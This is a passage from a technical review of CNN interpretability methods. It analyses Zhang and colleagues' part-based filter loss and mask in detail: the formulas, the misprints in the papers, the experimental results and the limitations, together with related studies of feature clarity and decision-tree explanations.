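| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
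| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest scores for clicking and agreement, so a feature can seem clear to people who misunderstand it.

The models' accuracy on three computer vision tasks did not significantly predict any of the scores. But with only six models, even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. For example, the correlation between how well descriptions fit and performance at dividing an image into labelled regions was −0.77, which was not significant.

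The clicking score correlated most strongly (0.91) with how far a feature's activation was confined to small regions of the image. This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that a clear peak in a unit's map did not make the unit easier to predict. But the earlier test required only a prediction of the average response, which doesn't depend on location, and it compared individual units rather than whole models. Colin and colleagues point out that DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, had a much higher clicking score than DINOv2. The two models also differ in other ways, so showing that local features are easier to understand would require training otherwise identical networks with and without that encouragement.

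## A training loss that ties each filter to one object part

Rotation, ablation and prediction tests examine filters produced by ordinary training, but Zhang and colleagues changed the training itself. They added a filter loss that pushes each filter in a high layer to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head, and a mask that removes activations far from the filter's strongest one.

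### The case for part filters

In the 2019 slides, Zhang argued for such filters with two imaginary conversations. In the first, a computer recommends surgery on a patient's head. The patient asks why, and the computer replies that two filters each detected a lesion in a different organ. In the second, somebody asks the computer to explain its road planning after a traffic accident. The computer lists what four filters detected: a tree, a person and two roads. The questioner finds that the "road" detected by the fourth filter is actually a river, and so knows which filter to fix.

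Both conversations depend on each filter having one meaning. If the fourth filter responded to roads, rivers and fences, we could not tell from its activity which of them the computer had detected. To trust the computer, the patient would also need to know how often the lesion filters are wrong.

Other methods of the time explained an answer by marking the pixels that contributed most to it. Zhang and colleagues object that someone then has to check the marked regions for every image. With part filters, a person could name each filter once and then read off which parts the network used. Zhang and Zhu describe a decision tree that lists, for each image, which filters contributed to the answer and by how much. They also hope that filters with clear meanings will let people train networks with fewer labels and merge several networks into one.

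Such explanations might reveal faults in a network. The standard example is a network that used the eyes to decide whether somebody was wearing lipstick. In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017) trained an AlexNet on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. When they covered the mouth on two faces or replaced it with a different mouth, the lipstick score barely changed.

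Ordinary testing would not have raised suspicion, because the network's error rate for lipstick was 8.1%, below the average of 11.1% across attributes. If people who wear lipstick usually wear eye make-up too, the eyes are a good clue in both the training and test photographs.

Zhang and colleagues found the fault by comparing attributes. For each attribute, they worked out which activations in the first convolutional layer raised or lowered its score. They then calculated how far each pair of attributes depended on the same activations, and compared the results with relationships that people had labelled using common sense. Smiling and black hair, for example, should be unrelated because they appear in different parts of the image. Lipstick was among the four attributes whose results differed most from the labels.

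The comparison also flagged pairs of attributes that the network was likely to get wrong. For the five most suspicious pairs, the network's accuracy was 40.2%, compared with 73.8% on ordinary images.

All of this was possible in an ordinary network, so although the lipstick example shows that good accuracy can hide a bad reason, it doesn't show that finding the reason requires one meaning per filter. *Directing DNNs Attention for Facial Attribution Classification using Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2019) also addresses this problem without part filters. Its method lets a user choose which features a trained network focuses on. It reports a large improvement in accuracy on CelebA, although mistakes in locating facial landmarks affected the results.

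### A template for every position

Zhang and colleagues change only the top of the network. They add a convolutional layer above the last one, with 512 filters in the VGG networks and 256 in AlexNet, and apply the filter loss to every filter in both layers. The lower layers start with weights from a network already trained on ImageNet, while the added layer and the fully connected layers start untrained. All the layers then train together.

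Consider one filter, whose feature map after ReLU is a grid *x* of *n* × *n* activations. The part that the filter should detect could appear at any of the *n*² positions, so the method uses *n*² positive templates, one for each position. A template is a grid of the same size as the map, and it describes an ideal map for a part at that position. Its value at row *i* and column *j* is

$$t_{ij}=\tau\cdot\max\left(1-\beta\,\frac{d}{n},\;-1\right)$$

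where *d* is the number of steps, counted along rows and columns, between that position and the template's peak. This way of counting is called the L1 distance. The constants are β = 4 and τ = 0.5/*n*². In the journal version, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, start from roughly the same β but update it during training.

There is also one negative template, for images in which the part does not appear. All its values are −τ. On a grid of three by three, the positive template for the centre and the negative template are:

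```
centre template             negative template
 -τ     -τ/3    -τ            -τ    -τ    -τ
 -τ/3    τ      -τ/3          -τ    -τ    -τ
 -τ     -τ/3    -τ            -τ    -τ    -τ
```

The positions next to the centre are one step away, which gives 1 − 4/3, or −1/3. The corners are two steps away, which gives 1 − 8/3, or −5/3, and the lower limit raises this to −1.

To measure how well a map fits a template, the method multiplies each activation by the template value at the same position and adds up the products:

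$$s(x,T)=\sum_{i,j}x_{ij}\,t_{ij}$$

The papers write this sum as the trace of a matrix product. The journal version reverses the second pair of subscripts, which would compare the map with a template reflected across its diagonal. The conference version sums position by position, which is evidently the intended formula.

The table gives the scores of four small maps.

| Activations in the map | Centre template | Top-left template | Negative template |
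|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in the centre | 3τ | −3τ | −3τ |
| 3 in the centre, 2 in the top-left corner | τ | −τ | −5τ |
| 3 in the centre, 2 directly above it | 7τ/3 | −11τ/3 | −5τ |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature map with a single activation of 3 at the centre scores 3τ with the centre template. Adding an activation of 2 in a corner lowers the score to τ, because the template's value there is −τ. Adding it directly above the centre instead lowers the score much less. With the negative template, an empty map gets the highest possible score.

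Zhang and colleagues let the template's values fall to −τ so that activations far from the peak count against the map. If the values stopped at zero, the template would ignore those activations. They measured distance by counting steps along the grid because this is faster than measuring it in a straight line, which would give a round template.

On larger maps, a positive template tolerates some spread around the peak. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces maps of 14 × 14 for its standard input, and the template values there are:

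| Steps from the peak | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, as a multiple of τ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.71 | −1 |

Activations up to three steps from the peak raise the score, and those further away lower it.

### From scores to the filter loss

The method then turns the scores into probabilities. The likelihood of a map under a template is

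$$p(x\mid T)=\frac{e^{\,s(x,T)}}{Z_T},\qquad Z_T=\sum_{x'}e^{\,s(x',T)}$$

where the second sum runs over the filter's maps for all the training images. For any one template, the likelihoods are therefore shares that add up to 1 across the images. An image gets a large share if its map fits the template better than the other images' maps do.

Suppose there are only three training images. One gives the single peak of 3 in the centre, one gives that peak plus the 2 in the corner, and one gives an empty map. With the centre template, their shares are 36%, 33% and 31%. The differences are small because τ is only 1/18 on this grid. If every activation were a hundred times as large, the image with the single peak would have a share of almost 100%.

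The method also needs a probability for each template before any map is considered. The papers assign α/*n*² to each positive template and 1 − α to the negative one, with α = *n*²/(1 + *n*²), which makes all *n*² + 1 templates equally probable. On a 14 × 14 map, the negative template gets a probability of 1 in 197, although a filter for one of six animals should not activate on images of the other five.

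The filter loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f=-\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x\mid T)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the image's average share over all the templates. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one thing from another. It is zero if each image has the same share under every template, because the map then gives no information about where the part is. It is largest if each map fits exactly one template. Its upper limit is log(*n*² + 1), or 5.28 for a 14 × 14 map with natural logarithms, so the loss can fall to −5.28.

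Larger activations make the templates easier to tell apart, as the three-image example shows. A network can therefore lower the filter loss partly by increasing its activations, without making the maps more concentrated.

The papers also use mutual information in another way, which is easy to confuse with this one. Zhang and colleagues expect a part filter to discard image information that is irrelevant to its part. The conference version describes this as maximising the mutual information between the image and the maps. The journal version correctly says "minimizes", since discarding information about the image lowers that mutual information.

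### Two entropies and what they miss

The loss splits into three terms that are easier to interpret:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f=-H(\mathbf T)+H(\mathbf T'\mid \mathbf X)+\sum_x p(\mathbf T^+,x)\,H(\mathbf T^+\mid X=x)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one outcome is possible. The first term is constant because the templates' starting probabilities are fixed, so training can lower the loss only through the other two terms.

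The middle term is the between-class entropy. It groups all the positive templates into one set, **T**⁺, and measures how uncertain it is whether a map fits one of them or the negative template. It is low if the filter is either clearly active or clearly silent on each image.

The last term is the spatial entropy. It leaves the negative template aside and measures how uncertain it is which positive template a map fits:

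$$H(\mathbf T^+\mid X=x)=-\sum_\mu \tilde p(T_\mu\mid x)\,\log \tilde p(T_\mu\mid x)$$

where $\tilde p(T_\mu\mid x)$ is the probability of the template for position μ, given that some positive template applies. The minus sign is missing in the conference paper, the journal version and the preprint. Without it, the term could never be above zero, and minimising it would favour maps that fit many positions equally. The derivation in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' preprint requires the minus sign, so its absence is a misprint.

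Suppose a cat photograph gives a map that fits the head template with probability 0.6, the leg template with probability 0.3 and the negative template with probability 0.1. The two part templates have a combined probability of 0.9, so the between-class entropy is calculated from 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.33. The spatial entropy is calculated from the head and leg shares of that 0.9, two thirds and one third, which gives 0.64. The loss weights the spatial entropy by 0.9, so the two terms add up to 0.90 for this image. If the filter stopped responding to the legs and the probability of the head template rose to 0.9, the spatial entropy would drop to zero and the total would fall to 0.33.

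The spatial entropy can be low even if a second peak remains, because it measures whether one position is much more likely than the others, and large activations can make it so even when the peaks differ only moderately in height. If *Z* is the same for both templates, the map with 3 in the centre and 2 in the corner makes the centre template only 1.12 times as likely as the corner template. With activations of 300 and 200, it is about 67,000 times as likely, although the second peak is still two thirds as high as the first.

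Neither entropy measures what the part looks like. A filter could respond to cats' faces in photographs taken from the front and to their tails in photographs taken from behind, and both entropies would be low as long as each photograph produced one peak. Zhang and colleagues write that the loss makes a filter respond to the same part in different images, but it does so only indirectly. A filter applies the same weights everywhere, so if it responds to both heads and legs, any photograph that shows both will tend to produce two peaks, which raises the spatial entropy. This does little to stop a filter from responding to two parts that rarely appear in the same photograph.

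The between-class entropy has a similar gap. Its formula contains no class labels, so a filter strongly active on cats and cars but inactive on everything else would also score well. The method applies the restriction to one class only when it calculates how to adjust the filter.

### Choosing a class and adjusting the filter

The method assigns each filter to the class whose images activate it most. It adds up the activations in the filter's map for each image, averages these totals over the images of each class and picks the class with the highest average. This uses only the class labels that the classifier needs anyway, so no one has to label parts or decide which filter should detect what.

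Because the method sums activations over the whole map, it can assign a filter to a class that produces many weak activations rather than one that produces a strong peak. Suppose a filter gives a single activation of 20 on every cat photograph and thirty activations of 1 on every dog photograph. The totals are 20 and 30, so the method assigns the filter to dogs, and training then suppresses its clear response to cats.

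Training adjusts a network using gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each activation rose slightly. An exact gradient of the filter loss would depend on all *n*² + 1 templates, but Zhang and colleagues use only one per map. For an image of the filter's own class, they use the positive template centred on the highest activation, and for any other image they use the negative template.

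The loss then pushes each activation in proportion to the template's value at its position. If a cat filter produces the map with 3 in the centre and 2 in the corner for a cat photograph, the centre rises and the corner falls at the same rate. For a dog photograph, all the active positions fall at the same rate. The loss doesn't push positions where ReLU has already set the activation to zero.

The papers' main text also omits a minus sign from the gradient, although the appendices include it. Without the sign, training would weaken the highest peak and strengthen distant activations.

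The push is also proportional to the map's likelihood under the chosen template, so maps that already fit well tend to receive stronger pushes than maps with a large second peak, which need more correction. The difference is slight at the original size of the activations (36% against 33% in the example above), but it grows quickly as activations increase.

Using one template also changes what the method does when the part is not visible. Suppose a filter for cats' heads receives a photograph of a cat from behind. The negative template was meant for images without the part, but because the photograph belongs to the filter's class, the method chooses the positive template centred on the highest activation, perhaps at the tail, and strengthens that activation. The training rule may then encourage the mixing of parts that it is supposed to remove.

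Zhang and colleagues justify the shortcut by arguing that, after the early stages of training, the chosen template fits far better than all the others. That is true only if activations are large. If the values of *Z* are again equal, a lone peak of 196 on a 14 × 14 map makes the correct template only 2.7 times as likely as a template seven or more steps away. A peak of 1,960 makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

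Zhang and colleagues multiply the filter loss by a weight λ and add it to the network's ordinary classification loss. In the preprint, they set λ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ times the average height of a map's highest peak. In the published versions, λ also falls in inverse proportion to the number of passes through the training images. If the peaks stayed the same height, λ in the tenth pass would be a tenth of its value in the first. The classification loss, which does not reward clean filters, therefore has more influence later in training.

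### The mask as a separate step

The mask uses the same templates as the filter loss. The loss affects the weights and is used only during training, while the mask changes the feature map before it reaches the next layer, both during training and when the finished network classifies images.

For each image, the mask layer finds the highest activation in the map and selects the positive template centred there. It then multiplies the map by the template, position by position, and sets negative results to zero:

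$$x^{\text{masked}}=\max(x\circ T_{\hat\mu},\,0)$$

where the circle stands for position-by-position multiplication and $\hat\mu$ is the position of the highest activation.

On the three-by-three grid, the centre template is positive only at its centre. The map with 3 in the centre and 2 in the corner is therefore left with a single non-zero value. On a 14 × 14 map, the template is positive up to three steps from the peak. The peak has 4 neighbours at one step, 8 at two steps and 12 at three, so the mask keeps at most 25 of the 196 positions, or 13%. If the peak is in a corner of the map, the mask keeps at most 10.

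This limit holds whatever the filter has learned. Suppose a filter responds to cats' heads and legs, eight steps apart on the map. If the activations are 10 at the head and 9 at the legs, the mask removes the legs. If the values are reversed, it removes the head. Seeing both meanings requires looking at the map before the mask is applied, or at many masked maps together.

The mask also reduces the activations it keeps. It multiplies the peak by τ, which is about 0.0026 on a 14 × 14 map, and activations three steps away by 0.14τ. Taken literally, the formula turns a peak of 10 into 0.026. Later layers can compensate with larger weights, since τ is the same for every map in the layer.

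The mask always uses a positive template, even for images of other classes, because the network has no class labels to identify those images when it is in use. Zhang and colleagues add that a filter is usually much more active on its own class, but the difference is not reliable enough to determine whether an image belongs to that class. A cat filter therefore still passes on the area around its highest activation in a photograph of a horse, however weak the activation.

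The next layer never receives the activations that the mask removes, so the classification loss can adjust the filter only through the positions that the mask keeps. If a cat's head and legs are both useful to the network, an ordinary filter could help reduce the classification loss by detecting both, but a masked filter can contribute only one of them per photograph. The mask could therefore encourage cleaner filters even without the filter loss, so Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with the mask alone.

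A masked activation can still depend on pixels outside the part, because the mask only limits where on the map an activation may be. In VGG-16, each activation in a 14 × 14 map has a theoretical receptive field 196 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. A filter with its peak at the mouth could therefore respond partly to the eyes, and the masked map would not show this.

### What the method assumes

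The loss assumes that each image contains a single object. If a photograph shows two cats, a filter that responds only to cats' heads produces two peaks. The filter loss then counts the weaker one as an error, and the mask removes it. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limit on where the method can be used. In their experiments with one animal class at a time, they used labelled bounding boxes to crop the photographs to the animals. Those experiments therefore used labels for where the whole object was, although the method needs no labels for parts.

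The filter loss also assumes that different classes do not share parts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the eyes of dogs and cats appear in different surroundings, so separate filters can detect them. But this rules out a filter for the eyes of any animal, even though such a filter would have one clear meaning. The loss also resembles the reward for class selectivity that lowered accuracy in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, although it also pushes each filter to activate at a single location. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues planned to design filters for parts that several classes share.

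If each filter belongs to one class, adding classes leaves fewer filters for each. A layer with 512 filters has on average about 85 per class for six classes and 17 for thirty. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it has roughly one filter for every two classes. Zhang and colleagues accept that accuracy may fall slightly with many classes unless the layer becomes much wider. The assignment rule also handles each filter separately, so one class could receive many filters and another none. The loss doesn't compare filters with one another, so several filters of the same class could all come to detect the same part.

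The third assumption is that a repeated pattern is a texture and not a part, which is why left and right eyes need separate filters. Zhang and colleagues argue that different filters can represent the two eyes because their surroundings mirror each other but are not identical. In practice, the templates enforce the distinction only by distance. Suppose a filter gives the same activation *a* at both eyes of a cat on a 14 × 14 map, and the template is centred on one of them.

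| Distance between the eyes | Score |
|---|---|
| One eye only | 1.00*a*τ |
| 2 steps | 1.43*a*τ |
| 4 steps | 0.86*a*τ |
| 7 steps or more | 0 |

Two eyes close together score higher than one, and the mask keeps both. When the eyes are seven steps apart, the pair scores no better than an empty map. Whether the method treats the eyes as one part or as a repeated pattern therefore depends on how large the cat's face is in the photograph.

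The assumption also makes the method unsuitable for classes that are easiest to recognise by their texture. A filter for a zebra's stripes would normally respond all over the animal, but the loss would push it to respond in only one place. Zhang and colleagues state that the method cannot represent textures well. They recommend it only for high layers, since filters in lower layers mostly detect textures and other simple patterns.

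These assumptions fit the animal classes that Zhang and colleagues used, but not the lipstick example. CelebA's attributes are not separate kinds of object, since a single photograph can be labelled "smiling", "wearing lipstick" and "black hair" at once, and the first two depend on the mouth. A mouth filter would be needed for several attributes, but the method would assign it to one and train it to stay inactive on photographs without that attribute. Using the method to check a face classifier would require a different rule for assigning filters, such as treating all faces as one class.

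## What the experiments with the part-based loss show

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on AlexNet, VGG-16 and two smaller relatives of VGG-16 called VGG-M and VGG-S. They used only animals, whose parts move about and are hard to locate, and took them from three collections of photographs with labelled parts:

- VOC Part has outlines of 107 parts across six animals: birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep.
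- The ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part dataset has boxes around the heads and legs of 30 kinds of animal.
- CUB200-2011 has about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, with marks at the centres of 15 body parts. Zhang and colleagues treated all the species as one class.

Most tests used a separate network for each kind of animal, trained only to tell that animal from other images. In the rest, one network had to distinguish all six or all thirty animals. Each modified network, which had both the mask and the filter loss, was compared with an ordinary network that started from the same pre-trained weights. The part labels served only to score the filters afterwards.

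### Two scores for a filter

The first score, part interpretability, adapts the method of Network Dissection. Zhang and colleagues kept the top 0.5% of a filter's activations and marked a round region of the photograph for each. In any one photograph, the filter matches a part if the marked region and the labelled part have an IoU above 0.2. The limit in Network Dissection was 0.04, but Zhang and colleagues think that parts call for a stricter test than textures or colours. The score of filter *f* is

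$$P_f=\max_k\;\operatorname{mean}_I\;\mathbf 1\left(\mathrm{IoU}^{I}_{f,k}>0.2\right)$$

where *k* runs over four or five large parts, such as the head or the torso, and *I* over the photographs that show the part. The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the filter matches and 0 if it doesn't.

A filter's score depends only on the part it matches most often. A filter that matches the head in 80% of photographs and the torso in 70% scores 0.8, the same as a filter that matches the head in 80% and nothing else. The score therefore measures how reliably a filter covers some part, and a filter that covers two parts can still score well.

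The second score, location instability, uses only the position of a map's highest activation. If a filter always detects the shoulder, its peak should stay at roughly the same distance from the head in every photograph. Zhang and colleagues measure that distance as a fraction of the image's diagonal and calculate its standard deviation over the 100 photographs that activate the filter most:

$$D_{f,k}=\sqrt{\operatorname{var}_I\left[\frac{\lVert p_k-p(\hat\mu)\rVert}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}\right]}$$

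Here $p_k$ is the centre of the labelled part, $p(\hat\mu)$ is the position of the peak, and *w* and *h* are the image's width and height. Distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three photographs would give 0.08. The final figure averages this value over two or three labelled parts and all the filters in the layer, and lower is better.

This score doesn't require a name for the filter's part or an estimate of how large a region each activation covers. But it assumes that the distances between an animal's parts stay fairly constant, and Zhang and colleagues note that it would fail for the head and tail of a snake.

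The score also ignores direction. Zhang and colleagues cropped the photographs to the animal, so a horse's head is about as far from the middle of the image when the horse faces left as when it faces right. A filter that always peaked in the middle might therefore score well too. They did not include a comparison with a fixed position, which would show how much this matters.

### Part scores and the mask

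Part interpretability rose in all four networks. The table gives the averages for VOC Part. The networks that classified six animals used softmax, which treats the classes as mutually exclusive.

| Network | One animal, ordinary | One animal, modified | Six animals, ordinary | Six animals, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | not tested | not tested |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.502 | 0.734 |
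| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.435 | 0.601 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.723 | 0.897 |

Among the 24 combinations of a network and a single animal, only VGG-S on sheep got worse, from 0.287 to 0.251.

Zhang and colleagues scored the modified filters after applying the mask, which can raise the score even if the filter itself is unchanged. Suppose a cat's head covers 4,000 pixels, and a filter marks 3,000 pixels around it, of which 2,000 are on the head. The IoU is 2,000/(4,000 + 3,000 − 2,000), or 0.4, and the filter counts as a match. If the filter also marks 6,000 pixels on the legs and the background, the IoU drops to 2,000/11,000, or 0.18, and the filter no longer matches. A mask that deletes the extra 6,000 pixels brings the IoU back to 0.4, so the filter matches again.

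To find out how much of the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 comes from cleaner filters, one would need the score of a network with the mask but without the filter loss. Zhang and colleagues trained such networks but did not report this score for them. They also did not report it for an ordinary network with an extra convolutional layer, although the modified networks have one.

The task also made a large difference. An ordinary VGG-16 trained on six animals scored 0.723, not far below the 0.770 of the modified networks trained on one animal. The scoring may explain part of the task's effect, since Zhang and colleagues tested each filter of a six-animal network only on the animal that activated it most.

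### Separating the mask from the loss

Zhang and colleagues did report the missing comparisons for location instability. The table gives the results for the top convolutional layer of networks that were each trained on a single animal category from VOC Part.

| Network | Ordinary | With an extra ordinary layer | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
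| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

In VGG-16, instability fell from 0.139 to 0.096, which on an image 224 pixels wide means the typical variation in distance shrank from 44 pixels to 30. The extra layer accounts for about a third of this improvement, and the mask for the rest. Adding the filter loss slightly raised VGG-16's average instability, with increases for four of the six animals. In the other three networks, it lowered instability by only 0.001 or 0.002.

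Part of the advantage over ordinary networks comes from an added ordinary layer, not from the mask or the loss. For birds in CUB200-2011, that layer alone reduced VGG-16's instability from 0.137 to 0.097, and the full method reduced it further to 0.076, so the layer accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

The mask leaves the highest peak where it was, so it cannot have lowered these scores just by hiding activations. It must have changed what the filters learned or the input they received from the layer below.

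Results for that lower layer suggest that its mask matters a great deal. The method modifies two layers, and Zhang and colleagues also measured the first of them in VGG-16:

| First modified layer of VGG-16 | VOC Part | ILSVRC Animal-Part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filters | 0.139 | 0.142 |
| Mask only | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| Mask and filter loss | 0.126 | 0.118 |

In the first layer, the filter loss helped more than the mask did. It lowered instability for five of the six animals in VOC Part and for all thirty in the other dataset, so chance is unlikely to explain this. But the total improvement was only 9% and 17% of the original values, much smaller than in the top layer. Even with the loss, the first layer's filters were about as unstable on VOC Part as those in an ordinary VGG-16's extra top layer (0.126 against 0.125).

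One explanation would fit both sets of results. Filters in the first modified layer receive ordinary, unmasked maps, so they gain only a little from the mask above them. Filters in the top layer receive maps in which the mask has already removed all but a small area, so their own peaks tend to fall where those areas overlap, with or without the filter loss. Removing one mask at a time would test this.

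### How concentrated the activations are

The best evidence for the filter loss comes from a third measure, semantic purity. Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of the maps' total activation, before masking, that lay in the area the mask would keep. In networks trained on VOC Part, adding the loss to the mask raised this share from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16, from 0.253 to 0.465 in VGG-M, and from 0.217 to 0.406 in VGG-S. The increases on the thirty animals were similar.

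Purity comes closest to measuring how chaotic the maps are because it includes weak activations as well as strong ones. The mask keeps at most 13% of a 14 × 14 map, so evenly spread activation would give a purity of no more than 0.13. The loss clearly makes maps more concentrated, but 43% of the activation in VGG-16 still lies outside the area the mask keeps, and the masked pictures don't show it.

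Purity is weak evidence that a filter has one meaning, though. It measures almost exactly what the filter loss rewards, so a rise mainly confirms that training worked as intended. A filter could be perfectly pure and still peak on the head in one photograph and on the tail in the next. Detecting this requires a measure that compares photographs, such as location instability, which the loss improved only in the first layer.

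The loss also made the activations themselves larger. For each filter, Zhang and colleagues averaged the highest activations on its own animal and on the other animals. In a six-animal VGG-16 that made a separate yes-or-no decision for each animal, the results were:

| | Own animal | Other animals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 40.5 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Mask and filter loss | 948.9 | 81.5 | 11.6 |

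The higher ratio means that each filter became more specific to one animal, as intended. But the loss was also supposed to keep filters inactive on other animals, and their activations on those animals grew sixfold. Training evidently lowered the filter loss partly by scaling up this network's activations. This scaling was much weaker with softmax, where activations on a filter's own animal rose from 67.0 to 106.7 and those on other animals fell from 6.0 to 5.1.

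### Which parts the filters learned

Zhang and colleagues write that the modified networks usually encoded the heads of animals in their top layer. They argue that this happens because the head is the most distinctive part of most animals, so it helps most with classification. Their pictures of selected filters do show many heads.

Their hand-made labels give a different impression. They inspected filters from a network for each animal in VOC Part and named the part each filter detected. The table combines their separate labels for the head, eyes, nose and mouth, side of the face, and ears and horns.

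| Animal | Head and its parts | Torso | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 19% | 37% | 44% |
| Cat | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Cow | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| Dog | 33% | 39% | 29% |
| Horse | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Sheep | 44% | 52% | 4% |

Cats and cows are the only animals for which most filters detect the head. Across the six animals, an average of 43% of filters detect heads and 40% detect torsos. For horses, three quarters of the filters detect the torso, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that filters learn the most distinctive part. This concentration fits a weakness of the loss, which doesn't discourage several filters from learning the same part.

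Nearly all the shares are multiples of 1/52, so Zhang and colleagues probably labelled 52 filters per animal, though the top layers of the VGG networks have 512. With 52 filters, sampling error could shift the horse figure by about six points either way, far too little to make heads the majority. The shares for each animal add up to 100% with no category for mixed or unclear filters, so the labels can't show how many filters still responded to more than one part.

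### Accuracy and robustness

The modified networks were less accurate at recognising one animal but more accurate at distinguishing six. These are the results for VOC Part, again with softmax for the six animals:

| Network | One animal, ordinary | One animal, modified | Six animals, ordinary | Six animals, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.40% | 93.93% | not tested | not tested |
| VGG-M | 96.82% | 94.17% | 81.93% | 88.03% |
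| VGG-S | 97.74% | 95.47% | 78.15% | 86.13% |
| VGG-16 | 98.66% | 95.39% | 89.71% | 91.60% |

VGG-16's 3.27-point drop in accuracy on single animals more than tripled its error rate, from 1.34% to 4.61%. The journal version also gives accuracies for networks with only the mask, apparently for the same single-animal task. VGG-16 reached 97.02% with only the mask, so the mask would account for half of its drop. In VGG-M and VGG-S, however, accuracy was one to two points higher with the loss than with the mask alone. The filter loss itself therefore does not consistently lower accuracy in these tests.

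Zhang and colleagues suggest that the six-animal networks improved because clear filters early in training made later learning easier. The extra convolutional layer may also have helped, but they did not report the accuracy of ordinary networks with that layer, so their results can't separate the two explanations. The improvement contrasts with Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, where rewarding class selectivity always lowered accuracy. Giving each filter one class is much easier with six animals, because the layer has plenty of filters for each.

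For thirty animals, Zhang and colleagues report an increase in VGG-M's accuracy from 96.73% to 97.99%. This is less informative than it looks because the figures average thirty separate yes-or-no decisions per photograph. If each photograph has one correct animal, a network that always answered "no" would score 29/30, or 96.67%.

The experiments also measured how well a single filter could recognise birds. A photograph was classified as a bird if the highest activation in the filter's map exceeded a threshold. With the part-based loss, the average accuracy over all filters rose from 72.1% to 82.4% in VGG-16 and from 68.7% to 75.1% in AlexNet. Each threshold was the value that gave the best accuracy, which raises the figures both with and without the loss. The gain is further evidence that the filters became more specific to their class, but a filter could achieve it by detecting any part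 of a bird, or several parts.

Modified networks were easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. In networks that recognise birds, the average size of the change needed fell from 0.00302 to 0.00243 in VGG-M, from 0.00305 to 0.00266 in VGG-S and from 0.00293 to 0.00280 in VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the modified networks relying on parts and neglecting textures. The VGG-16 difference is small compared with the reported spread of about 0.0014, so the evidence is stronger for the two smaller networks.

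### Decision trees built on the filters

The main application of these filters is a way to explain individual answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, reduce each filter's map to a single number, its average activation, on the assumption that the map has only one peak. They then approximate the network's score for an animal as a weighted sum:

$$y\approx\sum_d g_d\,x_d+b$$

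where $x_d$ is the rescaled average activation of filter *d*, and $g_d$ is how strongly the score depends on it in this photograph. The product of the two is the filter's contribution, so an explanation might attribute 2.32% of the score to a head filter and 0.72% to a filter for feet.

The weights differ between photographs. For example, a network might recognise a standing bird by its head and a flying bird by its wings. To find these patterns, the method starts with a separate explanation for every photograph of the animal, then repeatedly merges groups of photographs when doing so reduces accuracy only slightly. Each group shares one set of weights, and the method drops filters that contribute little. This produces a tree with a few common explanations near the top and the individual photographs at the bottom.

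The short explanations match the network's accuracy better than they match how it uses its filters. For VGG-16 on VOC Part, the level just below the top of the tree had 3.8 groups on average and an accuracy of 94.2%, compared with 95.4% for the network. But the contributions it assigned to the filters had an overlap score of only 0.22 with those calculated for each photograph, where 1 would be a perfect match. Raising the score to 0.67 took more than 360 groups, too many for a person to read through.

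The part names in the explanations are even less certain. Zhang and colleagues assigned each filter to the nearest part, choosing from a few large parts for VOC Part and from the breast, forehead, nape and tail for CUB200-2011. A filter that still responded to two parts would get one name, and the tree would attribute the filter's whole contribution to that part. Zhang and colleagues describe the explanations as approximate, partly because the filter loss only roughly makes a filter represent one part and can leave wrong activations in difficult images.

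### Residual networks and independent tests

Zhang and colleagues left residual networks out of the original experiments, and their decision-tree work describes the loss as incompatible with skip connections. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless applies the loss to networks with skip connections, as a comparison for its own method. The paper reports that the loss reduced accuracy on single animals in VOC Part from 97.77% to 93.30% in ResNet-18, and from 98.29% to 96.55% in DenseNet-121, which passes earlier maps on as separate channels.

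Shen and colleagues also found that the part filters cover only small, "ball-like" areas and leave much of the image unexplained, as would be expected from a diamond-shaped template around a single peak. In *PICNN*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) repeat the criticism and add that finding out which part each filter has learned still requires a separate method. They also say that training ignores classes. The loss's formula does ignore them, but the training procedure assigns each filter to a class.

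Neither study is an independent replication. Zhang is the corresponding author on the 2021 paper. Its accuracies for the modified VGG-16 match the 2018 figures to two decimal places, so Shen and colleagues probably copied them instead of training the networks again. No other group seems to have published a repeat of the original tests.

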